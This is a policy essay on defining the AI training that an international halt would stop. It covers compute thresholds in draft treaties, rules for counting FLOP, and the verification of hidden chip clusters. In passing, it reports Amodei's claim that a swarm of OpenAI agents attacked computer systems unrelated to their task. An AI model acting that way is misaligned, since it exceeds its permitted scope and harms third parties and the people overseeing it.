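# Defining the AI Training That an International Halt Would Stop, Years in Advance

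## What a halt has to define, and why years in advance

An international halt on frontier AI training is a proposed agreement under which states would stop developing AI models more capable than those that already exist, possibly for decades. Frontier models are the most capable of their day, and companies in the United States and China build most of them. Some advocates want a halt as soon as possible because they expect developers to build systems that nobody can control. Others only want the option to be ready if it is needed. In both cases, negotiators must define an activity that an inspector could find under way in a particular building, because a government that promised to stop "dangerous AI" would not know what it had promised. The activity that the agreement prohibits or suspends once the halt is in force is its *covered training*. Defining it would be hard at any time, and harder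 still if negotiators finished the text years before anyone used it, because training methods keep changing.

### Training, use and the line between them

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting these weights. In *pretraining*, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model predicts an enormous body of text and other data piece by piece. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but follows instructions poorly.

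*Post-training* is any training that comes afterwards. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Anyone who has a model's weights can post-train it again, months or years after its release. Engineers measure the size of all this training by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

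Using a trained model is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the model answers questions or carries out tasks. Inference needs far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that it takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model and a single cluster of a few chips to run it. Most proposals for a halt target training because a government can find a site with 10,000 chips much more easily than it can find every site with eight.

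The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states prohibit large training runs, approve and monitor medium-sized ones, and leave small ones alone. States would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the agreement's expert technical body could authorise special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes.

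Barnett, who is also a co-author of the MIRI draft, allows inference on existing systems only because he judges that none is catastrophically dangerous yet. If a developer had already trained one that was, governments would have to monitor its use too, even on quite small clusters. A model able to do AI research would be especially difficult to handle, because it could speed up progress without being trained further. Training and use are also hard to tell apart inside a data centre. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, so an inspector who sees chips running a model cannot conclude that no training is going on.

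*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, proposes a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Because this rule specifies the required use and forbids all others, drafters don't have to list the prohibited kinds of training. Auditors would still have to distinguish serving customers from training, and the forecasters regard the rule as a stopgap.

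### The case for an early text

Scher and colleagues expect political will to arrive suddenly, if it arrives at all, and want measures ready for leaders to negotiate and adopt when it does. If two governments mean different things by a "training run", it is better for them to find out before a crisis than during one. Barnett adds that delay could make a halt impossible, because chips may spread too widely for anyone to track, or methods may improve until a dangerous model needs only a small, unmonitored cluster. He argues for acting conservatively and soon because people may not recognise the point of no return when it passes.

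Lifland and colleagues are less worried about preparation, at least within one country. They think the US government could require American companies to slow down today with almost no setup, although preparation would make the measure cheaper and more effective. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a domestic order needs a definition that one government can enforce on a few companies it knows well, while an international halt needs one that rivals accept. It would be hard to do without those rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

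Agreeing the text early creates a *standby period* between the agreement and the start of the halt. How quickly the definition goes out of date depends on the phase. During standby, training remains lawful, and companies buy more chips and researchers publish better methods at full speed. Once the halt begins, training above the line stops, and methods should improve more slowly if the agreement also restricts research. Barnett thinks any restraint meant to last more than a few months needs some restriction on research. But a restriction that starts with the halt doesn't slow research during the years of standby.

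Scher and colleagues expect methods and data to improve before their own draft takes effect, so that models trained right at its limit will then be more capable, "potentially much more", than models trained at that scale now. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, three years of standby would cut the compute needed to one twenty-seventh.

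During standby, states that foresee a prohibition might also stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capacity, as Barnett warns. If the agreement lets existing models stay in use, developers would have a motive to finish large runs before the activation date. Some work during standby could help, however. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes a path to adoption in which the United States and China track their hardware and notify each other of major training runs before they accept any binding limit. Such records would show negotiators how far the technology had moved since they drafted the text.

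### Five tests for a definition

Drafters could define which training to halt by compute, measured capability, pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text it has not seen), or some combination. Five tests help compare these options.

1. An authority can apply the definition before training starts. A developer can declare a run's planned FLOP in advance, whereas nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet.
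2. It tracks danger. A line that catches a large weather model and lets through a small model skilled at breaking into power grids is in the wrong place.
3. Other states can verify it. Foreign inspectors can count the chips in a hall, but they cannot inspect an engineer's intentions.
4. It is hard to game. If the limit applies to each run separately, a developer can stop just short of it and resume next week under another name.
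5. It lasts. A limit that stops a dangerous model in the year of signature should still stop an equally dangerous one in the year of activation.

Barnett gives a stronger reason than administrative convenience for deciding in advance which training a halt covers. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, so a state that had honestly deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival. A definition that applies only to finished models therefore comes too late for deletion to be a reliable remedy.

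No simple definition passes all five tests, as the options listed by Lifland and colleagues show. Their ideal regime would cap risk itself, with a rule such as "less than 1% existential risk per month" and outside assessors to apply it. That would track danger as directly as possible, but they admit that the assessments would be subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them. The problem would presumably be worse between rival states, since each would have to trust the other's assessors. Another option is to count FLOP, which inspectors can check, but the count is a poor guide to what the model can do.

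A badly placed line can cover harmless training, such as a big model for medical images (*over-inclusion*), or miss dangerous training (*under-inclusion*). Scher and colleagues consider under-inclusion much worse, because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities and a limit set too high could be fatal. They therefore suggest prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit so low that several models already in public use exceed it. This choice depends on their estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will give more weight to the medicines and scientific results lost, and even a convinced supporter has to ask how long the public would tolerate a halt that stopped so much plainly useful work.

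A fixed compute limit that was tolerable when the agreement was signed can later cover both too much and too little. As chips become cheaper, more ordinary companies will train harmless models above the limit, and as methods improve, dangerous models will fit below it. Raising or lowering the limit would reduce one of these errors but make the other worse.

### The debate in late 2026

Public argument in 2026 has been mostly about "pacing", a looser idea than halting. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified capability level. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told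 Scientific American that he doubted Anthropic's call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, since Elon Musk, for one, would never agree.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 signatures, and Willison later counted 1,324, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out that they wanted mechanisms prepared for later and did not call for a slowdown now, so the letter is close in spirit to an agreement held on standby. It does not define the training to be paced, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful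 and slightly vague.

The signatories said they needed governments to act because of competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that many in the industry think a slowdown may become necessary, but that no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. The US government had already shown that it could interrupt the release of models that had finished training. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model because of officials' findings.

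Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they had.

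Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the attack on racing but asked why the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company then winning the race. By November, the difference between pacing and halting was explicit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. His outline for legislation still includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These limits would also need a definition, because a regulator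 has to know which development they cover.

The US government's main response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Neither article mentions a limit on training. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents,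 which Amodei applauded in his November essay. But Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

No international agreement in force appears to define covered training for the purpose of a halt, and working definitions exist only in proposals. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes international pacing as part of a larger policy package. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much closer to a legal instrument. It has fifteen articles, a council led by the United States and China, and a technical body that could revise most definitions unless the council objected. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Their draft defines covered training by counting FLOP.

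## Training compute as the dividing line

A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a training run counts as covered training. To apply one before a run starts, an inspector needs two figures from the developer's plan: the number of weights in the model, which engineers also call parameters, and the amount of training data, which they measure in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than a word. A standard rule of thumb then gives the size of the run:

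training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the chips multiply once by each parameter and add the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which agrees with the rounded 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. An inspector who used all 671 billion parameters would overestimate the training compute by a factor of about 18, so the plan has to describe the model's design as well as its size.

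The hardware provides a separate check on total compute, which also equals the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and the length of the run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, working at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days for 10^24. A developer who declared a small model but reserved ten times the chips it needed would have to explain the difference.

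### The limits in the draft treaties

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds four that set a numerical threshold for training compute. One is the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Another, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "pause button" that would work by restricting access to chips. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would channel frontier development through a single international body. The fourth, "How to not build AGI", is a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and it combines a cap on compute with licensing and legal liability. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) predates these four and is a complete draft treaty built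 around a FLOP limit.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Regulates training above | Duties in the regulated band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Developers show that they follow safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Developers report each run beforehand; inspectors approve and monitor it and can have it paused |
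| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | none given |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Developers obtain a licence |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Developers register the run and report its compute |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list its 10^25 threshold as a strict ban, and Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers. But in its discussion of thresholds, the earlier Al Ramiah paper mentions 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny".

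Some proposals also limit computing speed, measured in FLOP per second. *A Narrow Path* would ban anything faster than 10^19, and *Keep the Future Human* would cap the speed for running models at 10^20. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so these limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues set a much lower threshold and would require any cluster bigger than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility.

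Most of the rules for the regulated band apply before training begins. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would hand over its code and an estimate of the total compute, and give the technical body supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and could refuse if the code used a method missing from an approved list. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a variant published online to accompany a book by two of MIRI's leaders, is more lenient. It lets the developer proceed if the authority does not respond within 30 days, although the authority can give notice that it needs longer. Slow reviews would therefore delay research under the MIRI draft, but could let a run proceed unexamined under *Article IV*.

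### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

A training run of 10^27 FLOP costs far more than one of 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around $1 million. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated $70 million for 10^26, which implies about $700 million for 10^27. A ban at 10^24 would therefore bind many start-ups and some university laboratories, as well as the handful of very rich companies that a ban at 10^27 would bind.

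Much of the difference comes from what else each plan contains. Aguirre's cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Below it, he would control dangerous systems through licences, safety standards and strict liability for any system that is highly capable, general and autonomous. He concedes that a compute limit is blunt and, unless it is "quite low", unlikely to prevent human-level systems powerful enough to disrupt society. The MIRI draft has no licensing regime for large general models, so its training limit and research restrictions have to prevent superintelligence by themselves.

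The proposals also differ in what compute they count. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would include the compute spent on preparing data and on training any larger model used as a teacher, so some runs would have a higher total under Aguirre's rule than under the usual count. This makes his limit somewhat stricter than it looks, but not close to a thousand times stricter.

The rest is a judgement about how much progress to give up. Heim and Koessler distinguish limits set above, at and below the current frontier. A limit above the frontier affects few developers but may miss models that are already risky. A limit below it leaves a margin of safety but burdens people whose models turn out to be harmless. In 2025, 10^27 was above any model yet trained, according to Aguirre, and 10^24 was well below the largest. Miotti has proposed both. His 2023 treaty set the ban at 10^24 and stated that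 dangerous AI would need less compute over time. Yet the plan he published with colleagues two years later set it at 10^27, even though nobody had discovered in the meantime how much compute is safe.

The largest runs of 2026 are hard to place exactly against these lines, because leading companies seldom publish their training compute. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used for the biggest models was growing about fourfold a year, and in mid-2024 they put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. At the same pace, the frontier in late 2026 would be roughly between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27. This is plausible given the hardware, since 100,000 H100s reach 10^27 in four months at the working speed that Scher and colleagues assume, and sites of that size existed by 2025. So the largest runs of 2026 are probably hundreds or thousands of times over MIRI's limit and well over 10^25, but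 they may be on either side of 10^27. If some have passed 10^27, they exceeded the cap that Aguirre had set above every existing model less than two years earlier, and activating it now would prohibit a kind of training that companies have already done.

### MIRI's reasons for a low line

MIRI says it aims to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. It also says "nobody knows" how high a limit on training compute would be too high. The amount of compute needed to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself, is unknown.

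Researchers cannot yet reliably predict what abilities a given amount of training compute will produce. They have found relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute spent on pretraining and a model's error in predicting text. Companies use these laws to predict how well a large model will do from experiments on small ones. But treaty negotiators would also need to know what abilities go with a given error, and the laws apply only while training methods and data stay the same, which they do not. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt, if restrictions on research had stopped the methods from changing, but negotiators would have to choose the compute threshold before then.

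MIRI therefore describes its numbers as gambles. The ban at 10^24 FLOP is a bet that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute, using the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP go ahead without oversight, so that line is a bet that even illicit research after the agreement starts would not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train a superintelligence.

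The upper limit is a bet based on what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which they considered close to the state of the art in August 2025 and not dangerous in the relevant sense. They count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. Setting the limit below the compute of models already known to be tolerable leaves a buffer for better training methods, but the buffer may be small. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the permitted compute, so even at the lowest estimated rate of progress, threefold a year, a developer could match it within the limit after about one year. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years and suspected that the true rate of progress was faster. The buffer is larger, and would last longer, if measured against the largest models of 2025,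 which MIRI also judged not yet dangerous.

MIRI also thought the danger might be close. It noted in late 2025 that companies could no longer rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI planned to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIRI compared the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. This comparison supports a low limit only for readers who accept that the cliff is there. Those readers need not reject the limit for being arbitrary, because any number would be arbitrary and a limit set too low can be raised later.

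The lower line, 10^22 FLOP, has a more practical basis. Models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist would have to run half a million dollars' worth of chips for a week to reach it, so hardly anyone would break the rule by accident.

The appropriate compute limit depends on which harm the halt is meant to prevent. Someone concerned mainly about unemployment might want a limit low enough that no new model ever surpassed the existing ones, since even modest improvements could eliminate jobs. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and would accept some progress beyond the present frontier if it knew how much was safe.

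A commenter on MIRI's post warned that governments might dismiss 10^24 as extreme, because the European Union's existing law starts at ten times that amount and California's at a hundred times. The commenter suspected that legislators had chosen those figures for political feasibility. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis and hoped current regulators would find it useful. This doesn't answer the political objection, which matters because a limit can't protect anyone if rival governments won't sign it.

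### The case for compute and the objections to it

The argument for drawing the line at training compute, whatever the threshold, is that developers know the amount in advance, it roughly tracks capability, outsiders can verify it through the chips, and it is easy to measure.

The claim about advance knowledge is the most secure. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer could also cross a capability limit by accident, whereas it is much harder to use 10^24 FLOP by accident because, as Heim and Koessler point out, companies plan large runs carefully to control the cost. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of finished models are aimed at known dangers and can miss others, while a compute limit applies whether or not anyone has foreseen the danger. Plans can still change during training, so the MIRI draft would have the technical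 body approve a set of small modifications beforehand and require developers to report each one they make.

Critics have focused on the link between compute and danger. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler, who wrote partly in reply, accept much of this. They say that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, the error with its capabilities, and the capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as the error falls smoothly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack. Specialised biological models need about a hundred times less compute than general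 ones, so a limit designed for general models would miss most of them. Post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to be a good enough proxy for a first filter. They think regulators should use it to pick out the models that deserve attention, then test those models and decide what to require. They oppose using compute alone to decide which safety measures are mandatory, except for a few precautions or when the threshold is so high that only a few rich companies reach it. This approach is sensible for ordinary regulation but doesn't carry over to a halt. A ban at 10^24 FLOP has to rely on compute alone, because the developer never gets to build the model that regulators would test. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds,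 whereas MIRI combines the strictest possible requirement with one of the lowest thresholds anyone has proposed.

Defenders of a ban need a different reply, and MIRI's draft contains two. First, its restrictions on research should make compute a better predictor of capability once the halt begins, because much of the variation comes from some developers having better methods and data than others. Second, its exemptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles act as a second stage for harmless training above the line. The draft has no similar stage for dangerous training below 10^22 FLOP, which developers could carry out without reporting it. Whether compute is a good enough proxy then depends on how one weighs stopping harmless training against missing dangerous training.

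Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is difficult to game. With methods held fixed, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, whereas a developer facing a limit on a test score might lower the score and keep the ability. Better methods can produce the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard that as natural progress, not evasion. The distinction may matter to a domestic regulator, but in a halt, a dangerous model trained under the limit is equally dangerous whether its method is called progress or evasion.

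Whether outsiders can verify compute depends heavily on where the line is. Inspectors can watch chips in a declared building without learning a company's secrets. New chips are fairly easy to track, since one company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors and three companies make the fast memory they need. Chips that somebody has already bought and hidden are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a hidden site must be before outsiders can no longer find it. The table combines their findings for sites that nobody has deliberately disguised with the working speed that Scher and colleagues assume for the H100.

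| Size of hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container and looks like ordinary equipment |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling units resemble those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years | Satellites mostly find it by its large cooling plant |
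| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months | Very hard to hide |

Satellites could thus detect violations of a ban at 10^27 FLOP, at least at undisguised sites. They could not be relied on to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because a cluster in a shipping container could break it in four months. MIRI admits that clusters just over its limit of 16 chips probably cannot be monitored reliably, but it gave this problem little weight compared with the danger of a high limit. Finding the sites that satellites miss would require informers, sales records and intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They also caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public study,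 that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a determined state might hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

If a superintelligence took very little compute to train, governments could not enforce an adequate limit, however good their detection. One commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, would be enough, and concluded that plans should not depend on enforcing a limit. MIRI's research restrictions are meant to keep the compute required from falling that low.

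Compute is a single quantity that is easy to calculate and, unlike test questions, does not go out of date. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to count it. They consider the details unimportant as long as training runs are growing fourfold a year, because a run near the threshold will soon have successors far above it. A halt ends that growth. Developers who still want the best model they can legally train will plan runs just under the limit, and whether a run is lawful will then depend on differences as small as a factor of two in how its compute is counted. Both existing draft treaties would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but they would allow different amounts of training because they count differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or count the operations actually performed, whichever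 total is higher.

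## What counts as one training run, on one site or on many

An agreement that limits training to 10^24 FLOP needs to specify which operations count. Otherwise, two developers could train identical models and honestly report different totals because one included its failed attempts and the other did not. The agreement also needs a rule for adding up the operations when a single model is trained across several buildings or countries.

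### MIRI's definitions, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other methods of search or learning. Gradient-based methods, the standard ones, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The definition applies wherever the process happens, whoever owns the chips and whatever the model is for. The term "an AI" is also broad, and MIRI concedes that it may need to narrow it to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. Because the process must optimize parameters, the definition excludes work that leaves a model's weights unchanged, such as writing better instructions for the model.

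The definition also lists examples, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large-scale hyperparameter searches. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose themselves, such as how far to shift the weights after each batch of data. Developers find good settings by training many trial models and comparing them. Since the draft lists the search itself as a training run, it is most naturally read as counting the total compute of all the trials. Under that reading, 200 trials of 10^22 FLOP make one run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. But the list covers only "large-scale" searches, and Scher and colleagues give no figure for how large a search must be to count.

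Abandoned runs are harder to classify. Suppose a developer finds a fault in the data after 6 × 10^23 FLOP, deletes the model and trains a new one with the same amount of compute. Each attempt optimised a different set of parameters, so they seem to count as two runs under the definition, each below the limit. If the developer had instead fixed the data and continued from the existing weights, the training would have been a single run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and unlawful. This distinction is defensible because the final model benefits directly from all the computation only in the second case, but an inspector from a rival state might interpret the definition differently.

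It is also unclear which limit applies to a run in progress when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues treat any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training, for which the limit is 10^23 FLOP. A half-trained model was arguably already created, so its developer could add only 10^23 FLOP, while a developer who began a new model the next day could use ten times as much. Scher and colleagues may have intended this, since it discourages companies from rushing to start large runs just before the deadline, but they don't mention the case.

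The unit of computation also needs rules, because chips can work with numbers of different lengths. Shorter numbers are less precise, but arithmetic on them is faster and uses less memory. Scher and colleagues use the raw count of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, but give no rate for converting between formats. They do measure chip speed by multiplying operations by bit length, which would make a 32-bit operation worth two 16-bit ones and an 8-bit operation worth half of one. On that reading, 6 × 10^23 operations would count as follows:

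| Number format | 16-bit equivalent | Raw operations | Counted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24, over the limit |
| 16-bit | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |

Operations on shorter numbers therefore count in full. This is sensible in a text meant to last, because number formats have been getting shorter, and counting shorter operations for less would let the permitted amount of training grow with each step. Miotti's treaty, which defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, is more vulnerable to this growth. If an inspector converted by bit length, each 8-bit operation would count as a quarter of a FLOP, and a ban at 10^24 FLOP would allow 4 × 10^24 8-bit operations.

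Two common practices mix training with ordinary use of a model. In one, developers have a model write text and then train another model on it. Generating the text changes no weights, so on a literal reading it is not part of any training run, however much compute it takes. Scher and colleagues include data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and they would allow larger runs to use only methods that the technical body has approved. But the compute used to generate data with an approved method would still not count toward the FLOP total.

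The other practice is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates the attempts it learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from one takes about six. If the model learned from one in every ten tokens it generated, generation would take 20 operations per parameter for every six used for learning. A count limited to learning would miss more than three-quarters of the compute. MIRI's definition names reinforcement learning as a whole, so generating the attempts presumably counts, but the draft would be clearer if it said so.

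### One project with three totals

The European Union already has to answer these questions, because its AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to count that compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

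The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission includes compute that other models use to write training text, unless the text is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The rule leaves out compute that helped only by teaching the developers something, such as exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments. It also leaves out safety tests, the training of auxiliary models that score attempts in reinforcement learning, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new one learns to copy. Operations count equally in all number formats.

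The Commission also excludes calculations repeated to save memory. During training, chips can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Doing this throughout means running the model forward a second time, which adds about two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six, an increase of a third. MIRI's draft includes the repeated calculations because it counts operations performed.

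Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed the broadest count. They would include all the resources the developer uses to produce the final system, including those used for abandoned branches, repeated calculations, data preparation and the training of any parent model. They would even count multiplications by zero, which in theory contribute nothing but are still carried out by the chips. They would exempt resources that anyone can obtain free of charge, and work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. They praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting parent models, but the final version excluded those models.

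A hypothetical project shows how much the counting rules matter. A company wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. To write some of the training text, it has already trained a 20-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens. That model then writes 10 trillion tokens, and the company keeps the best of them. The company also searches for good settings, abandons one attempt at pretraining, and finishes with reinforcement learning, in which the new model writes 2.5 trillion tokens and learns from half a trillion. The table is in units of 10^23 FLOP, and a dash means that the stage does not count towards the total for the new model's main run.

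| Stage | Compute used | Scher and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for good settings | 1.0 | – | – | 1.0 |
| Abandoned pretraining | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 |
| Training the earlier model | 4.8 | – | – | 4.8 |
| Text written by the earlier model | 4.0 | – | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pretraining the new model | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | 2.0 | 2.0 | – | 2.0 |
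| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **20.6** | **8.0** | **10.8** | **20.6** |

Under MIRI's draft, the main run comes to 8 × 10^23 FLOP and could go ahead with approval. The search, the abandoned attempt, the earlier model and the reinforcement learning would count as separate runs, each small enough to be lawful. The same model would exceed a limit of 10^24 under the Commission's rules, and would exceed that limit by a factor of two under the rules of Casper and colleagues. MIRI's total depends on a literal reading of its draft. If the technical body decided that writing the training text was part of the process of optimising the model, the total would rise to 1.2 × 10^24 and the run would be unlawful.

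The broadest count comes closest to measuring what the developer put into the model, but it is harder to apply before a run begins because some of the resources were used months earlier, perhaps for several projects at once. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can cleanly assign basic research to one model, and they want developers to submit itemised reports that auditors can check. MIRI's count is narrower but fits its inspections, because the inspectors who approve a run have the code and data for that run and don't need to reconstruct the company's history.

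The counting rule also affects how strict the limit is. MIRI chose its limit of 10^24 by reference to an estimate for DeepSeek-V3 that matches the simple formula based on parameters and tokens. If negotiators adopted the broad count but kept the same limit, the ban would become about two and a half times stricter for the invented company without their saying so. They could raise the limit to compensate, but the right adjustment would differ between companies, because some generate far more text or abandon far more runs than others.

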